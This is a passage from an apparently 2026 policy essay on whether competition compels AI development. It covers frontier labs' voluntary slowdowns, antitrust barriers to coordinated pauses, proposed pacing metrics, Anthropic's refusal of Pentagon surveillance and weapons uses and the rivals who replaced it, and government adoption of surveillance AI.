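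The signatories included Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of the people describing the pressure had considerable influence over how fast their own companies moved. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The employees asked only for the means to set a limit later, a more modest request than that of the Staffordshire potters, who wanted a legal limit on working hours.

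OpenAI slowed down unilaterally within weeks. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next major model, and was slowing work on it, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). On 18 August it paused part of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI cited Astra's abilities and a recent security incident involving its models in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

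On the morning of 12 September, Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), competitors endorsed it the same day. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed soon after midday, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening, though he said the details needed working through.

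In a stag hunt, each side needs some confidence that the others will hold back, and public agreement among four competitors could help provide it. But their endorsements contained no date, limit or penalty. Altman gave the most definite response, saying that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators employee-like access, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

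### Pressure to keep going

ABC News listed competition, profit and pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown. Trump's administration did not want the United States to lose its lead over China, and Berkowitz saw no comparable movement in China to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to show investors fast growth.

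Altman resisted at least the last of these pressures. He said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The delay may also have had ordinary financial reasons, and OpenAI could afford to wait because it had raised $122 billion in March. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale in November.

Amodei accepted that China limited how far American companies could slow down. If they slowed by more than their lead, he wrote, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. But he thought slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

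On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Some of the audits are to be independent. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* says it leaves room for federal legislation later.

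*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." All six companies accepted the same checks, so signing put none of them at much of a disadvantage. The accord is therefore weak evidence that they would give up speed for safety, but it suggests that Trump's opposition to a slowdown left companies free to accept more scrutiny.

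### Two delays and their cost

In September OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after another security incident. Constantin reports that the company later said it had done so "at a real competitive cost". The halt affected only internal research. A Chinese news report, 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), notes that ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to software developers kept running.

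On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January (ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, getting AI systems to behave as people intend (Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

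Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If a company leads its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of that lead, and an 11-day halt uses up about an eighth. The six-week delay would use up only 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over China. On these figures, a company that slows down alone is at greater risk from American competitors than from Chinese ones, at least at first. An agreement among American companies could therefore remove much of the competitive disadvantage of a short delay, even if China did not join.

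Anthropic's investors did not punish the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) carried the news before noon in New York, and the shares closed up 15.9% that day. Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, so the rise added roughly $260 billion to its value. The price may have risen for other reasons, but this case does not support the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong's argument that investors force out cautious leaders. The rise also makes it harder to call the delay a sacrifice. Investors may have thought that better security was good for business, or that six weeks hardly mattered.

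Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) describes the wait as experimental and says it applies to research that expands AI's capabilities. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

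Suppose a company produces a stronger model every 60 days and uses each one to help build the next. If nothing useful happened during the wait, the effect would be as follows.

| Wait before using a new model | Length of each cycle | Models per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 6.1 |
| 14 days | 74 days | 4.9 |
| 60 days | 120 days | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 150 days | 2.4 |

The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models. Anthropic's self-imposed wait would still slow development much less than the wait it wants the law to impose on everyone. The difference could be because a company that waits alone falls behind, as the employees' statement implies.

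### What continued

Astra, the model that OpenAI slowed in early August, was on sale within five weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that the model did have critical hacking abilities and set out stronger safeguards for its release. By 11 September customers were using it so heavily that OpenAI was short of computing power. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, each its company's most capable public model.

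Anthropic's delay applies only to pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, so the company can keep selling its existing models and improving them in other ways. Most of the commercial cost will come later, when the postponed model would otherwise have gone on sale.

None of this breaks Amodei's promise. He wrote in September that pacing did not mean halting training, and that progress would "still seem fast". A company can truthfully say that it has slowed down while moving much faster than it used to. By METR's estimate, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October as a year earlier. If it kept up that speed but lost six weeks, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before.

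Outsiders therefore need to know how fast the company would otherwise have gone. Anthropic said it had originally planned to start in November, but it announced that date together with the delay. An evaluator with access to the company's plans could check whether the date was realistic.

Competition also limits what such evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR had wide access, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but rivals who cannot see each other's progress have less reason to believe the others have slowed down.

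### Four explanations for the delays

The companies said they slowed down for safety. Sceptics have suggested that the companies were short of chips, wanted good publicity or hoped to influence the law.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Real restraint | Companies give up time while rivals keep going, and wait longer if the safety work isn't finished |
| Shortage of computing power | Training stops when customers need the chips and resumes when there are enough |
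| Publicity | Delays are short and cheap, and companies advertise them |
| Bid to shape regulation | Companies show restraint while lawmakers are deciding, and propose rules that suit them |

A chip shortage fits OpenAI's situation in September quite well. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was using up its capacity. In the same week, news emerged that Altman had discussed a joint pause with rivals. Pausing training frees chips for paying customers, so OpenAI might have lost less than usual by pausing. But the September halt also followed a security incident, which a shortage does not explain.

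The shortage explanation fits Anthropic less well. Some of the employees it moved had been working on inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. A company badly short of computing power would probably keep them there, since they can reduce the computing power each answer needs.

Experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* doubted that OpenAI was willing to give its competitors time, and suspected that publicity played a part. The short length of the halt is consistent with their view. However, OpenAI had to admit that its safeguards had failed in order to explain the halt, which makes publicity a less likely motive. If the company was going to disclose the incident anyway, though, a halt would have made the news look better. Publicity is a more plausible motive for Anthropic, which had no incident to explain and whose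 announcement investors welcomed.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means an industry getting rules written in its own favour. Lawmakers were under pressure to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI, so the companies had a motive to propose something milder.

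OpenAI and Anthropic have now done part of what Sacks demanded. Anthropic announced its delay almost four weeks after the midterm elections, which is evidence against an election tactic. The company may still have wanted to influence legislation, since Amodei announced the delay in the same essay as his proposals for a law. But a sincere advocate of the law would probably have done the same to set an example.

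The companies probably did show some real restraint, though little was at stake. Gao was wrong if he meant that no company would stop any of its work unilaterally, because two companies did so within five months. But neither is known to have given up more than a few weeks, which fits the weaker reading of compulsion, that a company can hold back but loses ground by doing so. January will provide a harder test. If a competitor releases a much stronger model and Anthropic still extends its delay because its safety work is unfinished, the other three explanations will not account for that well.

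### Joint rules and antitrust law

A company that waits six weeks may lose its lead, but if all its rivals wait too, they stay in the same order. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for collective action among developers, combined with government measures that "shift incentives" and make developers easier to monitor. Anthropic and OpenAI are in much the same position as Schelling's hockey players, who would wear helmets if the league required everyone to.

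Companies cannot simply agree on such a rule among themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, American courts usually condemn the agreement without asking whether it did any good. If rivals promised each other not to train better models for six months, that would look a lot like an agreement to limit output.

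A concern for safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful. In 1969 the government sued the American car makers, alleging that they had conspired to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled. That delay would have harmed the public, whereas an AI slowdown is supposed to protect it, but after the engineers' case a company's lawyers could hardly rely on the difference.

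The law still leaves companies several options. Any company can slow down on its own. Companies can also publish safety methods. Within limits, they can develop common tests, which courts would judge by their effect on competition. They can also lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Congress can then impose a limit or exempt an agreement between companies from the Sherman Act.

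Amodei was therefore right to say in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman was also right that OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Antitrust law gives companies a real reason not to agree on a pause, though any of them could still pause alone. By deterring such agreements, the government helps create the pressure that companies complain about, and it could relax it without changing anyone's goals.

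### The dispute over what to measure

Limiting the pace of AI development also requires a way to measure it. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the single central measure. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman backed it as their "closest approximation of model IQ".

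To calculate perplexity, researchers show a model a text and record the probability it gave to each word, or piece of a word, before seeing it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, and a perplexity of 4. If the probability rises to one half, the loss falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

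Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures behind this objection. A lower loss means better prediction, and a higher index means greater overall ability.

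| OpenAI model | Loss, approximately | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to let loss fall below 0.90, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Companies might respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. They could also change a model's loss by adjusting how they train or test it.

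Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast loss falls at each company but not the loss values themselves. A common limit would require the companies to measure loss on the same text and keep that text out of their training data. Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combined measure would be harder to game but also harder to turn into a clear rule. Pachocki also wanted to use other measurements alongside loss, so the two companies partly agree.

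In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, "responding in kind". No law or agreement required either company to publish. The exchange is a small example of the race to the top, with OpenAI going first.

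## Whether another company steps in when one refuses

A company that postpones its own model still controls that model, but a company that turns a customer away can't control what the customer does next. If a rival sells the customer the same service a week later, the refusal hasn't changed how AI is used. For anyone who cares about how people use AI, whether a rival steps in therefore matters more than whether a company can afford to refuse.

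### How much a refusal prevents

A company's refusal can reduce a use of AI even if a rival steps in, because the rival may supply only part of the service, start later, or offer a worse product. For example, if a company refuses to run a surveillance service for a police force, a rival might supply 80% of the service, start six months later, and use software that is 10% less useful.

Over three years, the police never get 20% of the service, a loss equal to 7.2 months of full use. They lose another 4.8 months by waiting six months for the other 80%. They have that 80% for the remaining 30 months, but lose another 2.4 months because the software is weaker. In total, the refusal has prevented 14.4 months of use out of 36, or 40%.

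| Period considered | Never supplied | Lost to delay | Lost to worse software | Total prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 40% | 4% | 64% |
| 3 years | 20% | 13% | 7% | 40% |
| 10 years | 20% | 4% | 8% | 32% |

The delay accounts for most of the refusal's effect in the first year but very little after ten years. A refusal that only causes delay matters most when something else is about to happen, such as a vote on a law.

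The numbers don't measure everything the refusing company might care about. Worse software could lead to more wrongful arrests. If the company would have insisted on safeguards and its rival doesn't, refusing might even do harm.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

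Anthropic's chief executive gave the reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person involved.

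On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable" but that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it still refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider.

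On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Government lawyers later told a court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court.

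### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Unrebutted evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Michael had also told Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the designation, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a serious threat.

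On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk whatever its motives, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the department considered unreasonable. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, so it is not a neutral source on the ruling.

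On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree.

The government's side has a reasonable argument about control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for an exception. No commander would want to do that in a crisis. But this concern is a reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. Even if Anthropic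 wins both cases, it has no right to get the work back.

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government, rather than a rival's lower prices, caused this danger by threatening far more of the company's business than the disputed contract, which was worth up to $200 million. Even so, the success of Anthropic's share sale in November suggests that it could afford to refuse.

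### Who took the work, and on what terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

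The table compares Anthropic's limits with the terms OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and the wording of Google's contract as reported in The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

| | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits | Not allowed | Not allowed on a mass scale |
| OpenAI | AI may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data |
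| Google | AI "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | AI "should not be used for" it on a mass scale without appropriate human oversight |

OpenAI kept much of the limit on surveillance. The first version of its limit relied mainly on existing law, which would have left the government free to buy data. On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI added a ban on using purchased data to monitor Americans, though the word "deliberate" in the ban leaves some room for argument. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate contract.

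The limit on weapons is weaker, because the Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI relies more on giving the Pentagon access to the model only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety filters. The company says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. But a model in a data centre could still pick targets and send them to a weapon, so OpenAI's filters and staff would have to catch that.

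Google kept both limits, but they are little more than advice. It must adjust its safety filters if the government asks, and it cannot see what people do with its model on a classified network. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock says that Google's contract lacks even the guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI's seemed to contain.

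Anthropic's ban was clearer than either, but it too relied only on the customer's promise. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use. OpenAI argues that its filters make its limits easier to enforce, and it may be right if the filters work as described.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government document contains a clause asking for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the clause comes from a draft and that OpenAI rejected it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The clause is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but not that it got one.

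### What Anthropic's refusal prevented

The Pentagon almost completely replaced Claude for general work. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic had offered to keep Claude available during the move, so there was little delay. Michael added that users preferred ChatGPT and found Grok faster, though he had reason to call the change a success.

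But Anthropic had been willing to go on doing that work. It had refused only two uses, and outsiders cannot tell whether any company now supplies AI for them. OpenAI says that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, refusing that use prevented nothing. A Google researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run on a drone, so the limit on weapons may matter more for later models. The Pentagon replaced Claude quickly, which shows that Anthropic had little power over its customer, but does not show whether anyone has used AI in either of the ways Anthropic refused.

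### Project Maven changes suppliers

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from drones. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, some resigned, and Google let the contract expire the next year. After the protest Google also pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in 2025.

Palantir, a software company that had long worked for the military, took over Google's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. Maven grew from a video project into a system for managing military operations and choosing targets. In 2024 the Pentagon signed a Maven contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google's contract had been worth a few million dollars. Google's withdrawal may have slowed Maven at first, but the project's later growth suggests no lasting effect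 on the Pentagon.

The withdrawal did affect Google, which avoided much military work for several years. This is mixed evidence for structural compulsion. Google's staff changed what their company did, and its profits were in no danger, but the Pentagon still got its system.

Maven changed suppliers again months before September 2026, when Palantir, which had built Claude into the system, moved the work to other models. The first time, a different company built the system, but the second time Palantir mostly had to connect the same system to a different model. If customers design their software to accept several models, each supplier's refusal will disrupt them less.

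### Identifying strangers

In facial recognition, another company took longer to step in. Google built a tool that could identify people from photographs but decided not to release it. Eric Schmidt, then its chairman, said in 2011 that it was the only technology Google had built and then chosen to stop. In 2017, Facebook engineers tried out a cap with a phone attached that could name the people in front of its wearer, but Facebook did not release it either.

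Clearview AI, a small New York start-up that had no such doubts, copied billions of photographs from Facebook and other websites without permission and sold police a search engine for faces. The journalist Kashmir Hill brought it to public attention in The New York Times in January 2020. By then, the company said, more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used the search engine.

American police therefore had no comparable service for several years after Google's decision. The gap was shorter elsewhere, since a Russian app called FindFace could match strangers to social media profiles by 2016. Google's decision does not account for all of the delay, because facial recognition was much less accurate in 2011. As the technology improved and the software became cheap, a company with a few employees could build what only very large companies could before.

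Courts and regulators then imposed some of the limits that Google and Facebook could not impose by abstaining. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get consent before collecting data about people's faces. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States, and to stop selling to Illinois police for five years. It had already left Canada, whose privacy commissioners found its service illegal. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total, though Clearview disputes that their laws apply to it. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet.

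Other companies also weaken these rules by supplying what one company refuses to. American police kept using Clearview, and a website called PimEyes lets ordinary people search for a face. In 2024 two Harvard students connected PimEyes to a pair of Meta's camera glasses and showed that they could identify strangers in the street. Facebook, now Meta, had kept a similar device of its own from the public.

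Meta, Facebook's parent company, has gone back and forth on facial recognition. In 2021 it shut down the system that suggested names for people in photos and deleted more than a billion face templates. It also paid $650 million to settle a case in Illinois and, in 2024, $1.4 billion to settle one in Texas. It then brought facial recognition back for narrower purposes, such as catching ads that misuse celebrities' faces. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was planning to let its glasses identify people. An internal memo suggested launching while the groups likely to object were busy with other concerns. Meta's own refusal may therefore only have delayed its use of the technology to identify people.

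### When replacement is easy

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic quickly because it had prepared to. In July 2025 it had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Claude was at first the only one of the four companies' models on classified networks, but the other three had models that could do most of the same things.

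For a short time, Anthropic did offer something nobody else could, its flaw-finding model Mythos. The order in the California case cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos around April, soon after Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk. A supplier that nobody can match has much more power to set terms, but AI companies seldom hold that position for more than a few months.

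The cost of entry also affects whether another company steps in. Few companies can afford to develop a frontier model, whereas Clearview started with a few hundred thousand dollars. But a customer does not always need the best model. Anyone who can download the weights of a good enough one can run it without asking its developer, so no supplier can refuse.

Secrecy also makes it easier for another company to step in when one refuses, because staff, customers and lawmakers can't object to a sale they don't know about. Clearview signed up hundreds of police forces before most people had heard of it. One Google researcher told Nolan that many colleagues still didn't know about the company's Pentagon contract after Google had signed it.

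Staff had less influence at Google in 2026 than in 2018. Close to 600 signed a letter against the classified contract in 2026, and the company agreed to it anyway. A former employee told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had closed many of the internal channels they used to organise. Google could also point out that its rivals had already accepted the same terms, and that refusing carried legal and business risks. The prospect of being replaced by a rival had become an argument against refusing, and the government's treatment of Anthropic had strengthened it.

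The companies could in theory have refused together. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits, and some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same wording, the Pentagon could not have got a frontier model from anyone else. But such an agreement could have broken antitrust law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. AI companies would not be asking for money, but their lawyers would still worry that a joint refusal was illegal.

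A law can bind every supplier, or it can bind the customer directly. If Congress banned the Pentagon from using AI to monitor Americans with purchased data, it would not matter how many companies were willing to help.

### Whether a refusal changes laws and opinions

A public refusal can influence other companies, voters and courts, so measuring only what the customer can still buy may underestimate its effect. Suppose a refusal makes a law 5 percentage points more likely, though nobody knows whether that figure is realistic. If the law would halve the refused use across a market ten times the size of the contract, the expected reduction is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10, or a quarter of the use under the contract, even if a rival replaces the refused service immediately.

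The best evidence for such an effect is OpenAI's amendment of 2 March. Amodei had objected on 26 February that the government could legally buy data about Americans. After OpenAI announced its deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT and employees protested. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and OpenAI added a clause about purchased data. Customers could hardly have complained about this so forcefully if Anthropic had quietly signed. OpenAI may have wanted stronger wording anyway, but the timing and subject of the clause suggest that Anthropic's refusal improved the terms of OpenAI's deal.

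The effect seems to have faded quickly. Google's contract came two months later, contained weaker terms and attracted less attention. The Google researcher thought the company was hoping that people had "moved on". In Clearview's case, there is little sign that Google's or Facebook's restraint led to the rules. The Illinois law was older than Google's refusal, and the regulators acted after journalists exposed Clearview.

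A refusal can also lead to law that is worse for the company that refused. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, the next company to refuse will know it could lose much more than the contract.

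## How states use AI, and when they have held technology back

The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits because it wanted to decide for itself how to use AI. Governments buy from AI companies as well as regulate them, so the argument that AI use is compelled has to cover governments too. If rivalry or the wish to stay in power determines what governments do, we would expect very different governments to use AI in similar ways, and seldom to give up a technology that would make them stronger.

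### Facial recognition after unrest in China

Some of the most detailed evidence on government use of AI concerns the Chinese police. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. Police and other security agencies signed about 28,000 of these contracts with companies that make facial recognition software.

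When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, rose by about 18 incidents (one standard deviation), its security agencies signed about 0.7 more contracts for facial recognition in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations). The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter.

Growing cities might have both more protests and larger police budgets, so Beraja and colleagues allowed for local income, population and government revenue. They also used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious direct effect on police purchases. Unrest that they could attribute to the weather led to even larger purchases.

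Testing whether the software reduced unrest was harder, because the places with the most unrest also bought the most software. So Beraja and colleagues measured how much more unrest occurred when the weather favoured it. This increase was about a quarter smaller where the police already had one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as large where they had also bought high-resolution cameras. Facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools made no detectable difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run or more modern local governments.

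The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the analysis it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The data on unrest come from news reports in a country that censors the news, though the results were similar for more and less politically sensitive types of incident.

The companies also benefited. Two years after its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including more for commercial customers. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression and profit can therefore support each other, although Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

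The local officials in this study were responding to their own citizens, so Waltz's theory, in which the pressure comes from other states, does not explain their purchases. The purchases fit a simpler explanation, that governments buy tools to keep control when they fear losing it.

### Autocracies and democracies

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and more likely to import it from China, especially after unrest. An earlier version of the paper found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced technology from China, so low Chinese prices alone do not explain the pattern. The importing countries' institutions tended to deteriorate at about the time of these imports, but that may be because governments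 that are already becoming more repressive seek such tools.

Established democracies also use surveillance AI. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found it in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. By 2022 the number of countries where he found it had risen from 75 to 97. Rich democracies often have their own suppliers, which helps explain how they can use so much surveillance AI while importing less of it from China than weaker democracies and autocracies do.

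Feldstein's count shows that elections do not keep surveillance AI out of a country, but it groups very different uses together. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, looking for people on a watchlist, and reported 962 arrests. The force publishes its results, and people can challenge its methods in court. In Xinjiang, according to Human Rights Watch, a police system flagged people for using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours, and officials sent some of those flagged to detention camps.

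Democracies also differ. The European Union bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. In 2025, American immigration officers began using a phone app to identify people on the street by their faces. The type of government therefore seems to affect what officials may do with surveillance AI more than whether they acquire it, and a policy change can quickly reduce that difference.

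### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces, helped by Maven, Palantir's targeting system, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). On the first day, they hit about one target every 86 seconds, though planners may have prepared many of them before the war.

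On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. According to O'Connor, it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Associated Press (2026) reported that at least one American missile had struck the school, and that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings. The findings were still secret in late November, so most of what is known about AI's role comes from unnamed officials.

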